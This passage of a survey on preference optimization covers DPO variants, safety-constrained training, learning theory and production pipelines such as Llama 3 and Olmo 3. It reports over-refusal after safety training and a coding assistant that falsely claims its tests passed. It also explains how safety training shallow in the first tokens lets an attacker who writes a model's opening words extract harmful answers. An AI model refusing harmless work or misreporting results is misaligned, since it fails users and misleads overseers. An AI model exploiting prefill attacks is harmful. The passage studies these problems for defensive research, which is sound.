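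SafeDPO is simpler still. As *BSO* (2026) describes it, the method swaps the labels of any pair in which the preferred answer is unsafe and the other is safe, then trains with DPO in a single stage. It also adds a margin to pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer, a practical addition that does not follow from the original objective. SafeDPO needs only a safe-or-unsafe label for each answer, but it cannot weigh helpfulness against safety. A safe answer ranks above an unsafe one however much more helpful the unsafe one is, and a trivial risk counts as much as a serious one.

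One-shot dualization finds the multiplier before any training. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, show that the right multiplier minimizes a function that depends only on the reference model. For a cost limit of zero, it is

$$D(\lambda) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\, e^{(R(x,y)-\lambda C(x,y))/\beta}\Big]$$

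If the reference model gives A and B equal probability, this function is lowest at 0.5. In practice, the University of Pennsylvania team estimated the function from 128 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, then trained the policy once with the resulting multiplier. This avoids the repeated training that constrained DPO needs. But the multiplier no longer changes with the policy's behavior, so it cannot correct a run that ends above the limit. The estimate may also be poor if the reference model rarely writes answers that are both safe and helpful.

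Some newer methods replace the limit on average cost. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two: HC-RLHF, which requires the policy to satisfy the safety limit with high confidence, and RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs. The paper's own method leaves the model's weights unchanged and adjusts the balance between reward and cost while the model generates text. Overfitting also remains a problem. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, find it severe in safety training with DPO and trace it to models learning one answer in a pair much better than the other. Their variant adjusts how strongly training acts on each answer, and they report safer models with similar general ability.

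### Measuring safety without rewarding refusals

The measured share of harmful answers depends heavily on who or what counts them. On PKU-SafeRLHF data, Ji and colleagues found that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged only 5% of the unsafe question-answer pairs. At that rate, a model that gave harmful answers half the time would look about 97% safe. Their own classifier, trained on the same dataset, caught 94% of unsafe pairs but also flagged nearly 8% of safe ones. If a model gave harmful answers 2% of the time, this classifier would flag about 9% of its answers, most of them safe. Automatic classifiers can therefore help find large differences between models, but people need to check the results once harmful answers become rare.

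A model can also get a perfect safety score by refusing everything. XSTest, which Paul Röttger and colleagues released in 2023, tests for this with 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). It also has 200 unsafe prompts, so a model cannot do well by answering everything. RewardBench uses XSTest prompts in its safety category. OR-Bench, from 2024, applies the same idea to about 80,000 generated prompts.

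Wrongful refusals are common after safety training. Wachi and colleagues write that Safe RLHF often produces harmless but unhelpful answers. In the BeaverTails experiments, models trained with PPO on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data often declined to answer or left out detail. A group should measure wrongful refusals before and after training and report them alongside harmful answers. DPO can also make a model refuse too little, through likelihood displacement.

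### Safety in the first few words

A model that refuses correctly on these tests may still have changed less than one would expect from its scores. In 2024, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues compared safety-trained chat models from Meta and Google with their base models. On harmful requests, the two versions differed mostly in the first few tokens of the answer. When the researchers started a base model's answer with a few words of refusal, it usually went on to refuse, much as the safety-trained model did.

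The DPO loss may explain this. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) describes the usual setup, in which every pair has a safe and a harmful answer to the same prompt. The two answers often differ from the first word. Suppose the reference model starts with "Sorry" or "Sure" with equal probability. Changing those probabilities to 99% and 1% raises the margin by about 4.6 without changing anything the model would write after "Sure". The loss falls, but the model can still continue a harmful answer.

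This matters most for open models, since anyone who runs one can write the first words of its answer. Qi and colleagues trained models on examples that begin with harmful text and then turn into a refusal, which made the models harder to attack in this way. In their survey of DPO, Liu and colleagues describe a preference dataset for backtracking, which trains models to identify unsafe output they have written and reverse it. Both methods extend safety training beyond the opening words, but someone with the weights can still fine-tune the model to remove its refusals.

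### Harms these datasets leave out

The Peking University datasets cover only harm in the content of a single answer to a single question, and that coverage is uneven. Ji and colleagues note that BeaverTails has few examples of child abuse or animal abuse, and that its labellers had similar cultural backgrounds.

Deception by the model itself is mostly missing from the data. The categories include misinformation and mental manipulation, so a labeller can mark a false medical claim or a script for a scam as harmful. But if a coding assistant falsely reports that all its tests passed, the answer looks harmless to a labeller who sees only the text. To catch the false report, labellers would need a record of what the assistant did.

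The same problem applies to agents, which act through tools over many steps. Whether deleting a file is harmful depends on whether the owner asked for it. The cost model learns only from labels for single answers, which cannot capture this. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the multiplier method to models that also process images, but that does not by itself cover harmful actions.

Some small-scale work has begun on agents. Lan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems*, trained models to decide which personal details are appropriate to share for a given task. An agent booking an appointment, for example, may need to give the user's name but not their full medical history. About 700 generated examples were enough to reduce inappropriate disclosure substantially while keeping the models useful, and the improvement carried over to PrivacyLens, a benchmark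 with human annotations. The training used reinforcement learning instead of preference pairs and covered only one kind of harm. Answers were fairly easy to check against lists of permitted and forbidden details.

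## What learning theory has proved about preference optimization

An experiment shows how a method behaves on particular models and data, but usually not whether more data or better tuning would fix a failure. Since 2023, theorists have proved results that answer such questions under stated assumptions. Most of these results treat a whole answer as one choice from a list, and many assume perfect optimization. Their bounds are too loose to predict a real model's score, but they help explain why some failures occur and which remedies should work.

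### Caution about rarely compared answers

How well does a reward model trained on comparisons recover the true reward? Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, $r(x,y)=\theta^{*\top}\phi(x,y)$. In a language model, the features could be the last hidden vector, with the rest of the network frozen. The estimated weights $\hat\theta$ then approach the true ones as comparisons accumulate, but only in directions that the comparisons cover:

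$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_{\Sigma}\;\le\;\frac{C}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of comparisons, $d$ the number of features, $\delta$ the chance that the bound fails and $C$ a constant. The number $\gamma$ shrinks as the possible rewards get larger. The subscript $\Sigma$ means that each direction is weighted by how much the compared answers differed in it. If no pair differed in some direction, the bound gives no information about that direction.

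Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the bound, but it is still too loose for planning a dataset. A Llama model with 7 billion parameters has 4,096 features, according to Liu and colleagues. With 60,000 comparisons, the square root of the ratio of features to comparisons is about 0.26. If rewards can be as large as 5, however, $1/\gamma$ is about 150, which makes the bound useless.

The more practical result concerns what to do with the estimated reward. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which always choosing the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 points on average, however large the dataset. A pessimistic rule avoids this. It considers every set of weights $\Theta$ that fits the data reasonably well, and picks the policy whose worst case is best:

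$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_\pi\,\min_{\theta\in\Theta}\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[\theta^\top(\phi(x,\pi(x))-v)\big]$$

The baseline $v$ is the feature vector of some common answer, and it is included because comparisons only give information about differences in reward. Suppose answer A has an estimated reward of 1.0, give or take 0.1, and the rarely compared answer B has 1.4, give or take 1.5. The ordinary rule picks B because its estimate is higher. The pessimistic rule compares the low ends of these ranges, 0.9 and −0.1, and picks A. The pessimistic rule's error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ provided the data cover the best policy's answers, even if they don't cover bad ones.

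Zhu and colleagues tested this only in simulations, and their algorithm does not run directly on a neural network. Taking the lowest score from an ensemble of reward models is a rough substitute, and ensembles did reduce over-optimization in Coste and colleagues' experiments. The KL penalty is another possible substitute, since it keeps the policy near familiar answers, but it may be a weak one because Gao and colleagues found it no better than stopping training early.

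Under the same theory, OpenAI's practice of splitting each ranking into pairs still recovers the right reward. With enough data, though, a loss that uses the whole ranking gives a more precise estimate.

### When the KL penalty stops binding

DPO has a more specific problem with caution, which led a Google DeepMind team to propose identity preference optimization (IPO). Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, write preference training as

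$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\big[\Psi\big(p(y\succ y')\big)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $p(y\succ y')$ is the share of people who prefer $y$, the policy's answer, to a comparison answer $y'$, and $\Psi$ is any function that never decreases. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, RLHF and DPO both correspond to $\Psi(q)=\log\frac{q}{1-q}$. This function goes to infinity as $q$ approaches 1, and IPO replaces it with $\Psi(q)=q$.

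The difference appears even when a prompt has only two possible answers. Suppose the reference model gives each answer 50% of the time. The table shows how often the ideal policy gives answer A.

| Share of people who prefer A | Bradley-Terry reward gap | DPO, $\beta=1$ | DPO, $\beta=5$ | IPO, $\beta=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.4 | 80% | 57% | 57% |
| 99% | 4.6 | 99% | 71% | 62% |
| 99.99% | 9.2 | 99.99% | 86% | 62% |
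| 100% | infinite | 100% | 100% | 62% |

If everyone prefers A to B, no finite reward gap fits the data, and DPO's ideal policy never produces B, whatever the value of $\beta$. Under IPO, the gap in this example is $p-\tfrac12$, where $p$ is the probability that A is preferred. This gap cannot exceed 0.5, so the KL penalty still limits how far the policy moves from the reference model.

Most preference datasets have one label per pair, so every preference in them looks unanimous. Even if 80% of people prefer A, a single label records either a certain win or a certain loss for A. RLHF has some protection from this because developers usually stop training the reward model long before the gaps between its scores become extreme. DPO doesn't have that protection because it skips the reward model.

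The IPO loss, $\big(m-\frac{1}{2\beta}\big)^2$, comes from treating each label as a number. A win sets a target of $1/\beta$ for the margin $m$, and the same pair read in reverse order sets a target of 0, so the loss uses their midpoint, $\frac{1}{2\beta}$. The proof that this loss has one correct solution requires the data to include every answer the reference model can give.

*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO controls the probability ratio between two answers but not how far each answer's probability moves from the reference model's, so both answers can still become less likely. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that a policy can reach a perfect IPO loss and still rank the rejected answer above the preferred one. With $\beta=0.1$, for example, the target is a shift of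 5 units of log-probability towards the preferred answer, relative to the reference model. If the reference model favours the rejected answer by 6 units, a policy that hits the target still favours it by 1.

The experiments agree fairly well with the theory, since IPO over-optimized less than DPO in Rafailov and colleagues' summarization runs. But IPO still allows a lot of drift when $\beta$ is small, because its target margin grows as $\beta$ falls.

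### What the data have to cover

IPO still leaves the probability of answers outside the dataset uncontrolled. Coverage describes how well the training data represent the answers a policy might give, and *The Importance of Online Data* proves that offline methods such as DPO and IPO need more of it than online RLHF:

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}})=O\big(C_{\mathrm{all}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big),\qquad J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\mathrm{RLHF}})=O\big(C_{\mathrm{near}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big)$$

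$J$ is the KL-penalized objective, $\pi^*$ the best policy, and $\varepsilon$ the average squared error of the learned or implicit reward on the reference model's answers. $C_{\mathrm{all}}$ is the largest factor by which any policy could raise an answer's probability above its probability under the reference model. $C_{\mathrm{near}}$ is the same factor for policies within a KL divergence of $2R/\beta$ from the reference model, where $R$ is the largest reward the reward model can output. RLHF stays within this divergence because it measures the penalty on the policy's own samples.

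The proof that DPO needs full coverage uses three answers, one of which the reference model never gives. Xu and colleagues used a similar example, but this one allows only small errors on the answers in the data. Suppose the implicit reward is too low by 0.05 on both of those answers. With $\beta=0.1$, their probabilities fall to $e^{-0.5}$, or 61%, of the ideal values, so this small error moves the other 39% of the probability to the third answer.

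For a language model, $C_{\mathrm{all}}$ is finite but enormous. An answer with a reference log-probability of −50 allows a factor of $e^{50}$, about $5\times10^{21}$. The bound for RLHF can also be very large, so the comparison between the two matters more than the size of either. The RLHF bound depends on the reward model having a maximum output, which developers can enforce by clipping, whereas DPO's implicit reward has no natural maximum.

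The paper uses this analysis to design HyPO, which adds a KL penalty on fresh samples to the DPO loss. HyPO must generate text but needs no new labels or reward model. In Reddit summarization with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, it raised the win rate from DPO's 44.4% to 50.5% and reduced the KL divergence from 69 to 49. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 30.7%, against 28.4% for DPO. Since little else changed, these results are good evidence that the penalty helps, though PPO still had higher win rates on the summaries.

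However, coverage doesn't explain all of online training's advantage. In most of Tang and colleagues' tests, offline training on the pairs from an online run closed little of the gap.

Wide coverage can also make likelihood displacement useful. For example, three answers might be scored only on brevity, so that the shortest is best and the longest is worst. The data compare only the middle answer with the longest. DPO trains the model to favour shorter answers, which also raises the probability of the shortest. If all three start at 33%, the probabilities might move to 67% for the shortest, 24% for the middle one and 9% for the longest. The middle answer, which was the chosen one in the data, loses probability to a better answer that nobody labelled.

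### Two methods designed around guarantees

If the data lack good answers, an online method can go looking for them. Zhu and colleagues note that a learner should compare pairs whose differences the earlier data cover poorly. In 2024, Tengyang Xie and colleagues built a similar idea into exploratory preference optimization (XPO), which adds one term to online DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{XPO}}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

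Minimizing XPO's extra term makes the reference model's usual answers less likely, which leaves more probability for unusual ones. New labels then show whether the unusual answers are good. Xie and colleagues prove that XPO approaches the best policy even if the starting model rarely gives good answers. The proof assumes that the policy class can represent the best policy and that the space of answers is not too complex to explore. Ordinary online DPO could take an extremely long time to find an answer it almost never samples. The team's tests on language models were preliminary, so the case for XPO is still mostly theoretical. XPO also requires a judge that is reliable on unusual answers, and reward models tend to fail on those.

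Audrey Huang and colleagues, also in 2024, addressed the opposite case, in which the dataset is fixed and the policy should avoid unfamiliar answers. Their method, chi-squared preference optimization (χPO), starts from the weakness of the KL penalty. If an answer's probability rises from one in a million to one in a hundred, this adds only about 0.09 to the KL divergence. It adds about 50 to the chi-squared divergence,

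$$D_{\chi^2}=\tfrac12\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\Big(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}-1\Big)^2$$

Using both penalties changes the DPO loss only by replacing the log-ratio $\log z$ with $z+\log z$, where $z=\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Suppose one answer keeps its reference probability and another has a reward one point higher. With $\beta=0.1$, the DPO solution multiplies the better answer's reference probability by $e^{10}$, about 22,000, while the χPO solution multiplies it by about 9.

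The stronger penalty allows a guarantee that needs much less coverage. With $V$ as the expected true reward, and leaving out constants and the complexity of the policy class, it has the form

$$V(\pi)-V(\hat\pi)\lesssim\sqrt{\frac{C_\pi}{n}},\qquad C_\pi=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\Big]$$

for any policy $\pi$ one wants to compete with. The data have to cover that policy's answers, but not those of every possible policy. *The Importance of Online Data* conjectures that RLHF with an ordinary KL penalty cannot achieve this.

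Pipano and colleagues' longer runs on Llama 3 support part of the claim. χPO prevented most of the damage that extra epochs caused under DPO, but the model still ended up slightly worse than it started. A group with a good validation set could get a better result by stopping DPO after one epoch.

### When DPO and RLHF part ways

More coverage does not help if the network cannot represent the policy that the preferences call for. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, prove that with unlimited data DPO finds

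$$\hat r=\arg\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\sum_{x,y,y'}n_{x,y,y'}\;d_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p^*(y\succ y')\,\|\,p_r(y\succ y')\big)$$

DPO picks the reward in $\mathcal{R}$, the set of implicit rewards that the network can express, whose predicted preference probabilities are closest to the true ones, $p^*$. The distance for each pair is $d_{\mathrm{KL}}$, weighted by $n_{x,y,y'}$, the number of times the data compare that pair. If the true reward lies in $\mathcal{R}$, the counts don't affect the result. Otherwise DPO can't fit every pair exactly, and it fits the most common pairs best.

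Their example has three answers with rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives the answers probabilities proportional to $e^{-\theta}$, $e^{\theta}$ and 1, so it cannot raise the first without lowering the second. With $\beta=5$, the results are roughly as follows:

| Training | Reward 2 | Reward 1 | Reward 0 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
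| DPO, mostly comparing the second and third answers | 27% | 40% | 33% | 0.94 |
| DPO, mostly comparing the first and second answers | 37% | 30% | 33% | 1.04 |
| RLHF with the true reward | 37% | 30% | 33% | 1.04 |

With the wrong mix of preference pairs, DPO makes the best answer less likely and leaves the model worse than it was before training, even though every label comes from a sound process and the reference model covers all the answers equally. This is consistent with the coverage theorem, because the theorem assumes that the implicit reward closely fits the true one, which is impossible here.

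A one-parameter policy is an extreme case. Real networks have billions of parameters, but also vastly more possible answers. Nobody has measured how much of DPO's shortfall comes from this cause. Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which gives each answer in the dataset an adjustable offset to account for what the network cannot express. A penalty restricts the offsets to changes that would not alter the RLHF solution.

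They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The model scored 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO, 31.7% after IPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. The AuxDPO gain is surprisingly large, since training on chat preferences barely changed factual knowledge in Ivison and colleagues' tests. Part of the gain could come from answering in a format that the test software recognizes. The result makes AuxDPO worth trying, but does not show that its offsets work for the reason given.

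Reward models have limits too. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, compare the two methods with unlimited data and perfect optimization:

| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can express the best policy** | equal | DPO at least as good |
| **Policy cannot** | RLHF at least as good | either can win |

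If the reward model and the policy are limited in the same way, offline DPO and RLHF again perform equally well, and online DPO can beat both. If only the policy is limited, in some cases fresh samples do not help DPO.

Shi and colleagues reproduced these patterns with GPT-2-large, a 774-million-parameter model, on the PKU-SafeRLHF data. RLHF beat online DPO when they froze half of the policy's layers and used the true reward. DPO won when they trained only the last layers of the reward model. They imposed these limits deliberately, so the experiment confirms the logic but doesn't show which case applies to a typical project.

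They also cite DPO outperforming PPO on film reviews as an example of a weak reward model limiting RLHF, but a weak reward model doesn't explain why DPO also beat PPO when PPO used the true reward.

### Whether judging is easier than writing

In theory, a reward model cannot add information, because it learns from the same labels as DPO and sampling from the policy creates no new facts about people's preferences. Swamy and colleagues asked why training a reward model first so often works better anyway. They argue that for many tasks, judging an answer is simpler than producing one, much as checking a finished sudoku is easier than solving it. RLHF learns a simple reward model and then searches only among policies that are optimal for simple reward models, while DPO has to find the policy directly in a much larger set.

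The structure of a language model gives some support to this. A reward model scores the finished answer. A policy has to choose each token according to how good the rest of the answer is likely to be, so its task mixes the reward with a forecast of its own future text. Shi and colleagues prove that this can make DPO need more data. In a two-token task with $d$ features, of which only $k$ affect the first token's reward, the squared errors are of order

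$$\frac{k\log d}{n}\ \text{ for the reward model},\qquad \frac{d}{n}\ \text{ for DPO}$$

With 4,096 features, 10 of which matter, the ratio between the two rates is about 50 to 1. But Shi and colleagues cite evidence that 4 to 8% of features matter in a real reward model, which reduces the ratio to between roughly 1.6 and 3 to 1, ignoring unknown constants. The reward model's faster rate also requires a search that is impractical at scale, and the proof of DPO's slower rate applies only when the number of comparisons, $n$, exceeds roughly $d^2$, which is about 17 million here.

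In GPT-2 experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 pairs, explicit reward models predicted preferences better than DPO's implicit rewards as data became scarce. On RewardBench, DPO models also usually judged responses less accurately than dedicated reward models, although the models differed in training data as well. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against their explanation than against the alternatives. If their explanation is right, a separate reward model should help most on tasks such as mathematics and long writing, and little where a good answer is as easy to write as to recognize.

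All these comparisons treat the KL-penalized reward as the goal. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) argues that this is circular, because a proof that RLHF reaches its own objective doesn't justify the objective. The paper instead assumes an ideal language model $\pi^*$ whose probabilities determine people's choices:

$$P(y\succ y'\mid x)=\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)^\gamma}{\pi^*(y\mid x)^\gamma+\pi^*(y'\mid x)^\gamma}$$

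Here $\gamma$ sets how strongly differences in probability affect the choice. A method resembling DPO and one resembling RLHF both approach $\pi^*$ at a rate of $1/n$, but the one resembling RLHF has a better guarantee. The assumption that people tend to choose more probable answers also needs defending, because people can prefer an answer that an ideal assistant would rarely give, such as an unusually witty one.

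### What one score learns from people who disagree

Nearly all of these results assume the Bradley-Terry model. Zeng and colleagues derive it by assuming that a person perceives each answer's reward with independent random noise from a particular distribution. This assumption describes one slightly indecisive person better than a population with lasting disagreements.

Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell worked out in 2023 what a reward model learns from such a population. If the data compare all answers equally often, the fitted scores satisfy

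$$\sum_{y'}\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big)=\sum_{y'}p(y\succ y')$$

The left side rises with $r(y)$, so the reward model ranks answers by their average share of wins against all the others. This is the Borda count, an old voting rule that can rank one answer above another even when a majority prefers the second.

Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. A gets 60% of the vote against each rival, for an average of 60%. B gets 40% against A but 100% against C, for an average of 70%. The fitted reward model puts B about 0.3 points above A and predicts that B wins 58% of their direct comparisons, but B wins only 40%. If the dataset had left out C, A would have scored higher than B. The choice of weak alternatives can therefore determine which of two good answers a policy learns to give.

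B may be a reasonable compromise, since nobody ranks it last, but the developer never chose the voting rule, and the single score hides the disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed learning a distribution of scores for each answer, so that a wide spread reveals differences among labellers or criteria. On Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, which mix judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness, scoring answers cautiously, by the low end of their distributions, made reward models less likely to favour harmful answers to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). The separate labels in Safe RLHF address the same problem earlier, but only for criteria the developer has thought of.

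A bigger network cannot fix a mismatch of this kind. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measure it with the triangle-curl. Let $f(y,y')$ be the log-odds that people prefer $y$ to $y'$. For three answers, the curl is

$$f(y_1,y_2)+f(y_2,y_3)+f(y_3,y_1)$$

The Bradley-Terry model gives each response a score and treats the difference between two scores as the log-odds that people prefer one response to the other. The curl of three responses is the sum of the log-odds for A over B, B over C and C over A. Score differences always cancel around such a loop, so the model holds only if the curl is zero for essentially every triple. If 73% of people prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, the log-odds are about 1 for each pair, and 88% should prefer A to C. If only 73% do, the curl is about $1+1-1=1$ and no set of scores fits, even though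 the preferences consistently rank A first, B second and C third. Wills and colleagues prove that the average squared curl limits how far DPO's excess loss can exceed what the network's size and the amount of data explain. Under extra conditions, it also sets a minimum excess loss that no amount of network capacity removes.

If a model's expected loss is within $\Delta$ of the lowest possible value, the share of preferences it predicts correctly is within $\sqrt{2\Delta}$ of the best possible share. A gap of 0.01 in loss guarantees accuracy within about 14 percentage points of the best possible, and a gap of 0.0001 guarantees it within about 1.4. A prediction counts as correct if training raised the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other, which can happen even when both answers become less likely.

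Measuring the curl requires several human labels for each of the three pairs in a triple. Datasets with one labelled pair per prompt can't be used to measure it, and UltraFeedback's pairs don't show it because GPT-4 scored every answer before the pairs were formed.

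## What academic results show about production pipelines

A production pipeline has many more stages than an academic experiment, and companies publish only part of what they do. Some have published enough to show where they adopted DPO and what later replaced it.

### How Meta used DPO in Llama 3

The largest version of Meta's Llama 3 has 405 billion parameters, almost 60 times as many as Zephyr. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of training after pretraining. In every round, annotators compared answers from two different models, and Meta trained a reward model on all the comparisons collected so far. The best recent model then generated 10 to 30 answers per prompt, and the reward model picked one of them for the SFT data. DPO came last and mainly used the newest comparisons, whose answers were most like those of the current policy.

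Meta kept the reward model as a filter and did no online reinforcement learning. It also tried PPO and reported that DPO needed less compute on large models and performed better, especially on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. Meta's paper gives no scores or settings for PPO, so the report is good evidence of Meta's preference but weak evidence about which method is better when both are tuned equally.

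Meta made two changes to the DPO loss. It added an SFT term with a weight of 0.2, partly to stop the probability of the chosen answers from falling. Razin and colleagues later tested adding an SFT term as one remedy for this problem, known as likelihood displacement. Meta also left formatting tokens out of the loss. Both answers in a pair contain the same end-of-turn marker, so standard DPO trains the model to make it more probable in one answer and less probable in the other. Meta saw models repeat themselves or stop abruptly, and suspected that this conflict was the cause.

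Meta used the same $\beta$ as Zephyr, 0.1, but a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, which is 20 times Zephyr's. A small group searching around Zephyr's settings would probably never have tried a rate that high.

### Tülu 3, Olmo 3 and delta learning

Open chat models such as Zephyr and Tülu 2 did well in conversation but lagged in mathematics and precise instruction following. Ai2 designed *Tulu 3* in late 2024 to close that gap. The pipeline runs supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name the project coined. Ai2 released the data and code for every stage, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports reusing the recipe for models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters.

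Olmo 3, from late 2025, keeps the same three stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a Think version, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and an Instruct version, which answers directly. Ai2 and its university partners released the pretraining data and intermediate checkpoints as well as the final weights.

The team added delta learning to this pipeline after the older way of making preference pairs had stopped improving. They first tried to update the UltraFeedback method by using newer models to write the answers and a newer GPT model to judge them. The table shows the results for a 7-billion-parameter Instruct model in development.

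| Preference data for DPO | Average on nine benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 51.9 |
| Data from OLMo 2 | 55.5 |
| Newer models and a newer GPT judge | 55.4 |
| The same, with weak models always included | 56.3 |
| The same, with the worst answer always rejected | 57.4 |
| Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B, without a judge | 57.6 |
| Size-based pairs and GPT-judged pairs together | 60.4 |

The newer models had probably all become too good, so the chosen and rejected answers hardly differed. Deliberately including bad answers restored the contrast. The combined data did best, but about 70% of its lead over the size-based pairs came from a single reasoning benchmark, so its advantage may be narrower than the average suggests.

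For the Think model, more SFT on Qwen3 32B's answers lowered the average score from 70.3 to 64.5, while using the same answers as the chosen responses in DPO raised it to 72.9. DPO also helped when RLVR followed, raising the average from 71.9 with SFT and RLVR alone to 74.1, though each figure comes from one run.

Geng and Lambert note that Hugging Face's SmolLM3 ended up with a similar preference data setup. An idea tested on an existing 8-billion-parameter model became part of a complete pipeline within about half a year. However, the controlled evidence for delta learning comes from smaller models, because the Olmo team developed its recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer and then quickly applied it to the 32-billion-parameter version.

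### From preference pairs to specialist teachers

By then, other developers had made reinforcement learning central to their pipelines. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, trace the change to DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025. DeepSeek first applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, with no SFT, and used the resulting model to seed the main model's reasoning. The main model then went through SFT, reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, more SFT on selected answers and a final round of reinforcement learning, with no separate stage for preference pairs.

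A single reinforcement learning run becomes harder to manage as developers add tasks. Lambert and Timbers write that training on mathematics, code and agent tasks together eventually improves some skills while weakening others. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA's report on one of its open models, adds that each subject gets only a few examples in any batch. Several developers now train a separate specialist model for each area and then combine the models.

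The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) introduced a method for this called multi-teacher on-policy distillation. The final model, called the student, writes its own answers, and a specialist teacher scores every token in them. In NVIDIA's notation, slightly simplified, the student maximizes

$$\sum_i \lambda_i\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_i,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \log\frac{\pi_{T_i}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\Big]$$

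Here $D_i$ is the set of prompts for subject $i$, $\pi_{T_i}$ is that subject's teacher and $\lambda_i$ is its weight. If the student gives a token a probability of 40% and the teacher gives it 80%, the term is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, and training makes the token more probable. If the teacher gives it 10%, the term is about −1.39, and training makes it less probable. RLVR usually gives one reward for a whole answer, while distillation gives a signal for each token. Like PPO and online DPO, distillation trains on the policy's own samples.

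*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a pipeline in which distillation from more than ten teachers replaced the final mixed stage of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek found that estimating the signal from the sampled token alone often made training unstable, so it compares the teacher's and student's probabilities across the whole vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens. NVIDIA also used more than ten teachers for Nemotron 3 Ultra, distilling them into the student, training new teachers from the improved student, and distilling again.

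These recipes still use human preferences, but mostly to train the specialists. NVIDIA trained its chat teacher through several rounds of RLHF, using a reward model that generates reasoning before a score. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) lists human preference and safety among its twelve specialists. DeepSeek no longer trains a separate model to output a single score. For tasks that a program cannot check, it uses the policy itself to judge answers against written criteria, and reports needing only a small set of human annotations. Neither DeepSeek nor NVIDIA lists a DPO stage in these pipelines.

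Not all developers have made this change. According to Lambert and Timbers, Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 combines three specialists through SFT on their outputs, and the published recipe for Kimi K2.5 does not mention multi-teacher distillation. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026) reports a distillation stage for Super but none for Lightning. An alignment teacher had the largest share of Super's distillation, at 30%.

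Small groups can study parts of this method too. *No Pain, More Gain* (2026) trained and merged specialists on A100 GPUs, partly with reinforcement learning prompts that NVIDIA had released. In *Branch and Consolidate* (2026), a student model recovered 97% of the average improvement of six specialists, compared with about 80% for the best earlier method. The student and the specialists were the same size and started from the same model, which made the specialists easier to combine than teachers from separate projects.

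### What a small study cannot observe

Academic experiments mostly use existing preference labels, whereas Meta collected new ones in each of the six rounds of Llama 3's post-training. It also gave annotators harder prompts as the model improved, so the labels covered the model's current weaknesses. Problems can build up over repeated rounds. Models had written most of Meta's training data, and in the early rounds Meta found too many emojis, exclamation marks and apologies in it and had to filter or rebalance it.

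Open pipelines have done little to narrow this gap. Olmo 3 runs its three stages in sequence, and its new preference pairs come from differences in model size and from a GPT judge. Dai and colleagues came closer by collecting new human labels in three rounds for Safe RLHF, but they used a much weaker model and had a narrower purpose. The gap matters less for mathematics and code, where a program can check new answers in every round.

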